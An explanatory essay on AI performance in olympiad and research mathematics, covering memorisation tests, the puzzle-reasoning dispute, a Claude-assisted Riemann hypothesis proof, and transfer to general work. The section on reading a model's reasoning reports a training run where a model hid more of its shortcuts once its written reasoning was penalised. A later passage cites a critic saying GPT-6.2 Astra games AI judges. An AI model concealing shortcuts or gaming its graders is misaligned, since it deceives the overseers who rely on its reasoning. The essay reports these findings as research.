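The most informative proof is RedNote's unusual solution to problem 3, which uses induction instead of graphs. Epoch AI had suggested comparing AI proofs with the organisers' guide, and expected that any proof not in the guide would probably be an uninteresting grind like AlphaProof's. RedNote's proof doesn't fit that description, at least according to the national gold medallist who admired it. Induction is a familiar method, so the originality lies in seeing how to apply it to this problem.

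### Altering the problems

Changing a problem should expose a system that has memorised the answer. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale for Google DeepMind in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. For part of their benchmark, IMO-Bench, experts and language models altered 400 short-answer problems from past olympiads by renaming objects, changing numbers, rewriting equations or adding irrelevant material.

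An Austrian problem from 2017 asks for the largest possible value of x + y + z when x, y and z are positive and 16xyz = (x + y)²(x + z)². The altered version asks for the largest possible perimeter of a triangle whose sides a, b and c satisfy a²b² = 2(a + b − c)(b + c − a)(c + a − b). Replacing the three brackets with x, y and z gives the original problem with 32 in place of 16, which changes the answer from 4 to 8. A model that remembered only the old answer would get the new problem wrong, but one that remembered the method could still solve it.

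| Model | Original problems | Altered problems | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75.0% | 73.1% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| o4-mini | 71.4% | 67.9% | 3.5 |
| o3 | 63.9% | 61.1% | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.8% | 23.0% | 1.8 |

The drops are small. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about one correct answer in twenty, and some of that loss must come from the added distractions. Luong and colleagues mention a gap of up to 11.2% for o4-mini, but their table shows a gap of 3.5 points overall and nothing close to 11.2 in any subject. Memorised answers therefore explain very little of these scores, though memorised methods could explain a lot more, since most of the alterations leave the method intact.

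Problems that require only a short answer also let models guess. One problem asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried functions of the form g(x) = ax + b, found g(x) = 5x, and declared it the only solution without considering any other kind of function. The answer is right, but the argument would earn almost nothing at an olympiad.

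IMO-Bench therefore has a separate set of proof problems, and human experts graded the proofs. Its advanced part has 18 new problems written by IMO medallists, six altered problems from IMO 2024, and six unchanged problems from USAMO 2025.

| Model | New problems | Altered IMO 2024 | Unaltered USAMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think, IMO 2025 version | 61.1% | 76.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, public version | 31.7% | 40.5% | 52.4% |
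| Gemini 2.5 Pro in Huang and Yang's pipeline | 17.5% | 19.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5 | 15.9% | 33.3% | 19.0% |
| o3 | 15.1% | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| Grok 4 Heavy | 11.1% | 7.1% | 76.2% |

Grok 4 Heavy seems to have had prior exposure to the USAMO problems. It came out about four months after the exam, and its score falls from 76% on the USAMO to 11% on the new problems. Technical failures account for some of the gap, because three of the 18 new problems got a zero when the model did not respond. But full marks on all three would have raised its score only to about 28%. The new problems may also be harder, although GPT-5 and Google's IMO model did about equally well on both sets. The USAMO has only six problems, so the exact size of the gap means little, but it's hard to see how a general ability to write proofs could produce such different scores.

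Google's IMO model scored 61.1%, which suggests instead that its ability carries over to new problems. However, Google wrote the test and used it while developing the model, marking 170 internal systems on the advanced problems. Its developers could keep the versions that did well, so the problems were not as new for Google's model as for its rivals. That could have added some points, but probably not enough to explain a score more than three times GPT-5's.

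Some of the failures are hard to reconcile with recall. One of the easier problems is a modified version of a 1994 USAMO question about 101 stones in a circle, each red, white or blue, with no two neighbours the same colour. The task is to decide whether repainting one stone at a time can swap all the reds and whites while the only blue stone stays blue. A stone can change colour only if its two neighbours match, so repainting never changes the number of places where white follows blue minus the number where blue follows white. This difference starts at 1 and would have to end at −1, so the swap is impossible. Solutions to the original had been available for decades, so a system that relied mainly on recall should have done better than these models, none of which found a useful invariant.

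These tests are from the summer of 2025, and the models in them are long out of date. New contests and unpublished research problems, such as First Proof's, provide better evidence about current systems.

### The dispute over puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from researchers at Apple, questioned whether reasoning models reason at all. The researchers tested models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. They also wrote less working on the puzzles they failed to solve.

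*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) blamed much of this on the answer format. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves, and the models had to list them all, which would take more than 160,000 tokens at five tokens a move. When the critics asked for a short program that prints the moves, several of the same models did very well in preliminary tests. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the experiments also included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution.

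Even without a limit on length, a longer list of moves gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets one move in 10,000 wrong, it has a 90% chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks (1,023 moves) without an error, but only a 4% chance with 15. Its scores would collapse as disks were added, even though its ability had not changed.

The Apple researchers replied that the models had begun to fail at River Crossing well before the puzzles became unsolvable. They also gave the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so that the models only had to carry it out, but they still failed at about the same point. To rule out the puzzle's fame as an explanation, the researchers repeated this with a less familiar one, Checker Jumping. The models broke down even sooner, although it needs fewer moves.

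That last result is the hardest for the critics to answer, because neither output limits nor a steady rate of errors can easily explain it. Their own best result is weak for a different reason: the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise (move all but the largest disk aside, move the largest, then move the rest back on top), and a model could write it from memory. The dispute bears more on whether 2025 models could follow a long procedure without error than on whether they could find a proof, since olympiad proofs take a few pages and the hard part is usually choosing what to try.

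### Can we read the reasoning in the model's own words?

Signs of recall may not appear in a reasoning model's written working. The working is also a product of training, and a model can write a convincing derivation for an answer it reached in some other way. A student who has seen the solution can do this too, and can even include made-up false starts.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A reader of the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model had become more honest. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

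The figures show that a model's working can become less informative without looking any worse, but they come from an unusual training error and do not measure how often olympiad systems hide recall. If a model would write similar working whether it had derived a proof or remembered one, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and reading the working should hardly change anyone's view of which it did.

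Companies rarely publish a model's full working. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the results on open problems that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with anything labelled a reasoning trace, and that these were compressed summaries of the model's attempts. The finished proof is more useful, since anyone can check whether it is correct and compare it with earlier work without relying on the model's account of its reasoning.

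### Problems with no known answer

A system can't recall the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but some problems are called open only because nobody has noticed the solution. Tao had tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them were already in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found published answers. The mathematician who runs the list of problems called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".

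OpenAI's 372 results from October 2026 are much stronger, with 63% presented as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem that their paper claimed, so some of the results need care. Leech and colleagues put the average computing time per result at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which rules out 10,000 agents working on each problem. It is harder to tell how much people contributed through the instructions, because so few of the prompts are public.

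In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reported that his favourite trick, along with two papers built on it, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with a certain object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". The model had plainly learned the trick from the literature, but it also found two places where the trick worked and nobody had used it, and it supplied the rest of the proofs. Sauer says that mathematicians, too, are known for applying the same few tricks again and again.

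### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, except some well-understood ones, have real part exactly ½. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic acknowledged that the result drew on decades of earlier research. Two of its mathematicians validated the paper and wrote a short note for experts.

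Scientific American, citing Anthropic's account, reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and had 60 subordinate copies of itself vet its approaches. People did little more than encourage it with messages such as "keep going". The number theorist James Maynard told the magazine that none of these approaches could lead to the hypothesis itself. Even a share of 100% would not be enough, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros would not lower the percentage.

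Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude on the full proof, which he announced on 20 November 2026 and which consists of 17 million lines of Lean. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that he had not written a conventional paper at the time of the announcement and that he estimated the written-out proof at more than 250,000 pages.

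*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof within a day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted every step.

People contributed much more than encouragement here. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's description of the work. Alpöge had the two of them combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and guided them to the right analogue for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His example is Claude's choice of how many times to repeat a certain construction, which he expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall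 out of their chairs". The argument descends from one Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem, so it too starts from known mathematics.

Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the announcement came the day after the company went public, as Novaknown notes. The computer checks settle whether the proof is correct, but only Alpöge and his session records can show who had which idea.

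Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses the extensive human guidance and concludes that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone. He is right that nobody should credit the proof to Claude by itself, but one successful collaboration doesn't show whether Claude could have managed without Alpöge. Alpöge could not have given Claude a finished solution, because nobody had one. His guidance counts against Claude's independence much more than against its ability to reason.

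### The invariant subspace problem

Anthropic says its next major result involved less human guidance. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation over the complex numbers has an eigenvector, a direction that it only stretches or rotates within itself. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that the line in that direction is an invariant subspace, meaning that the transformation never moves a point out of it.

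In infinitely many dimensions, a transformation can have no eigenvectors. One example turns (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …), though it still has an invariant subspace, the sequences that begin with 0. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded transformation of a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional space closest to ordinary geometry, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page proof that the answer is no, with an explicit counterexample.

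Anthropic credits the result to an internal Claude model and says that its researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the formal version from scratch, ran it through three checkers and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. The last point matters because mathematicians had long known counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces, and restating one of those would have been recall. Claude may well have drawn on the older constructions. Specialists can work out how much it took from them because the proof is only five pages long, and they could not easily do the same with 17 million lines of Lean.

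### Are these results mostly searches?

AI systems may choose problems where a large search can find a counterexample, with little need for an argument. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. AI systems solved some alone, and people solved others with heavy AI help, so the count measures what people and AI systems can do together.

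Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues give a similar figure for OpenAI's October release (78 of 372, or 21%). Most of the other results prove general statements, which cover infinitely many cases and so can't be proved by checking examples one by one.

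## Does olympiad success show general intelligence?

A system can reason well about mathematics and still do badly at most other work. General intelligence here means competence across many unlike tasks, including those with unclear goals and those whose results nobody can check quickly. Olympiad problems have clear goals, and trained markers can usually agree on a score within a day or two, so a gold-level result can't by itself show general intelligence in this sense. It could still be a good sign that the wider ability exists or is coming.

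Some people think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is already here. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said so when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) sets the standard for AGI at matching most human experts on most intellectual work done on a computer, and thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets it. Mollick calls the model "jagged" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

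### Why OpenAI expected the ability to carry over

Alexander Wei and Sheryl Hsu, of OpenAI's olympiad team, told Scientific American in 2025 that they had chosen general-purpose methods in the hope that these would also work outside mathematics. Wei measured progress by how long a skilled person needs for a task. Models had gone from primary-school sums that take a second or two, to AIME problems that take about 12 minutes, to IMO problems that take 90 minutes, and he expected the tasks to keep getting longer.

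Earlier reasoning models did best on problems with one right number, which a program can check. Proofs are harder to mark because they can be mostly right, or right but badly written. The same is true of reports and advice, so Hsu argued that a training method that works for proofs might work for them too. Wei added that giving "no answer", as the model did on problem 6, would be a useful habit anywhere, since chatbots often give confident answers when they don't know.

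The obvious objection to treating olympiad success as evidence of general intelligence is that contest problems are short and self-contained, and people agree on how to mark them. Wei accepted part of this, calling mathematics a good proving ground because readers agree about a proof more readily than about a poem.

If general methods explain the score, later models should improve at all kinds of work, including work without a clear answer. If the objection is right, they should improve most on tasks with a definite answer, however hard.

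### From mathematics to programming and physics

Some models reach gold level in more than one subject. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and 439.28 out of 600 at that year's informatics olympiad, and solved 10 of the 12 problems from the ICPC World Finals. But for the ICPC, the model wrote up to 1,000 programs per problem, and NVIDIA submitted those that passed an initial filter to the judging software. A human team that submitted hundreds of wrong programs would have received a large time penalty.

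SU-01, a model of similar size, does well in mathematics and physics. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built it from a model that was already competent in both subjects. They first trained the model to imitate 338,000 worked examples, mostly solutions, with some checks and repairs of earlier attempts. Each pass began with the examples least familiar to the model. They then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward depended at first on the final answer and later on the whole proof, which DeepSeekMath-V2 graded.

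When SU-01 simply wrote out its answers, it beat the gold threshold in the 2024 and 2025 physics olympiads but reached only bronze level on IMO 2025 and USAMO 2026. With repeated checking and repair, it scored 35 on both mathematics papers. On the USAMO, that score was ten points above the gold threshold and matched the highest among 340 students.

SU-01's training set for reinforcement learning included olympiad physics problems, so its results show that one training recipe works for both mathematics and physics, which is a weaker claim than that skill transferred from one to the other. A better sign of transfer is that SU-01 had the best overall score among models of its size on FrontierScience-Research, a set of research-style questions outside the olympiads.

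The best evidence that models can go beyond contests in a field with definite answers comes from theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at about $2.30 each. Chandra and colleagues at first thought it had made several more mistakes, but when they checked more closely, they found the errors were in the experts' own solutions.

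One problem asks for the Page time, a turning point in the life of a black hole, in a four-dimensional model. A human solver would probably find a paper on the five-dimensional version, adapt its equations, and write a program to solve them numerically. One of that paper's authors took about a day to do this. Two weaker systems, built on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.

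Astra still solved 46 of the problems without internet access, although many depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. They tested each system only once, and a few problems may have leaked because some contributors had used AI to work out their own answers. But these calculations require a solver to adapt what it remembers, and Astra did so almost every time. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that when experts re-marked other leading physics tests, models scored close to the maximum there too.

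Astra's strengths go beyond science. Latent Space reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs. Hsu had said that OpenAI would build the olympiad methods into models after GPT-5, so Astra may well have benefited from them. Nobody outside the company can tell how much, because Astra is also a newer model with much other training.

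GPT-6 Astra's abilities are uneven even among tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

A gold-level score doesn't guarantee success even in research mathematics. Kimi K3 reached gold level on the 2026 IMO in both Cline's and Deedy Das's tests, but a system built on it solved none of the ten research problems in First Proof's October test. Reviewers found major errors in every solution the system submitted and thought it generally weaker than OpenAI's best model of December 2025. The system cost about $2,000 to run, while Astra solved seven of the same problems for $36, so a lack of computing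 power is unlikely to be the reason it failed.

### Gold level with three billion active parameters

Nemotron-Cascade 2 has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, far fewer than the leading models. Yang and colleagues describe how NVIDIA trained it, starting from a base model that had already learned from general text:

1. Imitation. The model learned from millions of worked examples, most of them written by larger models. They included 4.4 million responses to competition mathematics problems and about 816,000 examples of writing and checking proofs. Others covered programming, science, conversation and the use of tools.
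2. Following instructions. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 responses to each request, and a program checked them against requirements such as "under 200 words". Training made the better responses more likely.
3. Mixed practice. The next stage combined multiple-choice science questions, office tasks with software tools, and answers in a fixed format.
4. Recovering lost skills. Three earlier versions of the model, each strong in one area, acted as teachers while the current version wrote responses.
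5. Human preferences. A separate model compared pairs of responses and rewarded the ones that people would probably prefer.
6. Long documents. The model practised answering questions about texts of up to 32,000 tokens.
7. Contest programming. NVIDIA used only 3,500 problems, having removed any that a larger model solved eight times out of eight. A program earned a reward only if it was completely correct.
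8. Software repair. The model fixed faults in real projects, with rewards from another model's judgement or from running the project's tests.

In the fourth stage, a teacher scores every token the student writes. The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.4, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.1, the score is about −1.39 and training makes the token less likely. This gives the student much more detailed feedback than a single mark for the whole answer.

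NVIDIA needed this stage because training a model in one skill can make it worse at another. Some of the reinforcement learning shortened the model's working and could make it worse at mathematics, and training on human preferences could make it worse at following instructions. NVIDIA would have had much less to repair if skill in one area reliably spread to the others.

None of the reinforcement learning stages focused on olympiad mathematics. The mathematics teacher was the model as it stood after the first stage, so most of its skill at proofs probably came from imitation. The proof examples came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a far larger model that had reached gold level. A small model can apparently learn to write olympiad proofs from a larger one without learning everything else the larger one can do.

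The model also had plenty of computing power during the exam. With NVIDIA's standard setting, it produced 128 proofs of a problem and checked each one 64 times, or 8,192 checks before the first round of revisions. The setting allowed up to eight rounds.

The score of 35, exactly the gold cut-off, is slightly uncertain. The solution to problem 2 had long coordinate calculations that were hard to check by hand, so another AI model marked it instead of NVIDIA's former medallist.

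Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is about the same size and also has 3 billion active parameters. The table compares the two models on some of the tests Yang and colleagues report.

| Test | What it measures | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | Short answers to olympiad problems | 79.3 | 74.8 |
| IOI 2025 (of 600) | Olympiad programming | 439.3 | 348.6 |
| ArenaHard v2 | Quality of answers to users' requests | 83.5 | 65.4 |
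| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 76.1 | 84.2 |
| LongBench v2 | Understanding long documents | 40.3 | 59.0 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with software tools | 58.9 | 81.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 50.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks on a command line | 21.1 | 40.5 |

Nemotron-Cascade 2 has the best olympiad results of the models in the table, but it is the wrong choice for most of the tasks further down. It still has a broad range of skills. It repairs half of the software faults, answers users' requests better than Qwen does, and beats NVIDIA's own Nemotron-3-Nano, which shares its base model, on nearly every test. But NVIDIA trained it separately for most of these skills, so its training on proofs contributed little to that range.

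### Work without an answer key

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

Newer models did not pass either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of other tests. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work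 by people.

A model can average 82% and still fail every task, because one serious fault can spoil otherwise good work. For example, a report with accurate figures but the wrong headline finding isn't ready to publish. The test covers a few tasks at one research organisation, whose staff were in effect judging whether a machine could replace them. Still, they applied the standard they use for one another's work, which is rare in tests. The best average rose by 17 points in about a month, so the result may not hold for long.

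Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why models do better on standard tests than at work. Test designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to mark and often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do. Developers sometimes train models for particular tests. Olympiad problems are also easier to mark than most work, and some developers have trained models specifically to solve them.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, tests one skill that is hard to mark, choosing between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test keeps only 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

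Even experts find this difficult. Before the discussions, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above chance. On the final 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement at 77%. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, give or take about ten points. Almost all the other models were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were both among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

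Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one fits it. That fault could be fairly simple to fix. A model can also agree with researchers and be wrong, since the experts may share a fashionable view that later turns out to be mistaken.

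Models do better when somebody else has chosen the question. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well they plan experiments on a given problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human experts on it. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to come up with better questions. Chandra and colleagues have the same impression in physics. They find that AI systems propose problems that dwell on details people might find uninteresting.

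*IdeaTaste* (2026) measures this difference. It gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models took up many of the same topics, but matched the actual ideas at only 18% of the human level. This is partly a test of conformity, because a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026 gets no credit.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. This is one critic's judgement, based on using the model and on other users' mostly negative reports, but it fits the low score on Epoch AI's tasks. Such difficulty would be strange in a system with general intelligence as defined here.

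Even in mathematics, models are weakest at the parts of the job that have no single right answer. In First Proof's October test, referees thought only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. About a third of the solutions from ProofCouncil, the winning system, received negative average marks for their writing.

On the whole, the objection predicted these results better than OpenAI's argument did. Models have improved at everything, but they are much further ahead on problems with a definite answer. Their performance depends less on how hard a problem is than on whether anyone can check the result.

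### Daniel Litt's forecast, sixteen months on

Two days after OpenAI announced its IMO score in July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He pointed out that IMO contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years.

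Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis sixteen months later. Litt's answer was a poor forecast, although Alpöge supplied important ideas for the proof. Litt's reasoning holds up better, because he was asking what a gold-level score implied, and Kimi K3 shows that a model can have one and still fail at every research problem it tries. He also allowed that some or all of the obstacles he listed might soon be overcome, or might have been already.

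His list began with long context, the ability to keep track of a large amount of material. This is no longer much of an obstacle in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is almost certainly longer than any model can take in at once, so Alpöge and Claude must have built it in pieces that Lean could check.

Lean also checks for consistency, and models working without such a checker still make mistakes. In Chandra and colleagues' test, GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 solved some problems only with internet access and others only without it.

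AI systems have become much better at long-term planning when the goal is fixed. Claude worked through hundreds of failed ideas in its August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis and still produced a new result. Systems have more trouble changing the goal. A good physicist who gets stuck will look for an easier problem that is just as interesting, and Chandra and colleagues find that current systems are not good at this. Alpöge provided that kind of direction in the work on the full proof.

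Unclear rewards remain the biggest obstacle on the list. Training works best when something can reliably tell good output from bad, and Epoch AI's tasks and TASTE are hard because there is no easy, reliable way to do this. Using another model as the judge creates another problem. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing output that an AI judge will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

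Litt's remaining obstacle, a lack of training data, has mostly disappeared in areas where a model can write the examples and something can check them. NVIDIA obtained its 816,000 proof examples from another company's model. Data on research judgement still has to come from people, and the discussions among researchers in TASTE produced only 92 usable comparisons.
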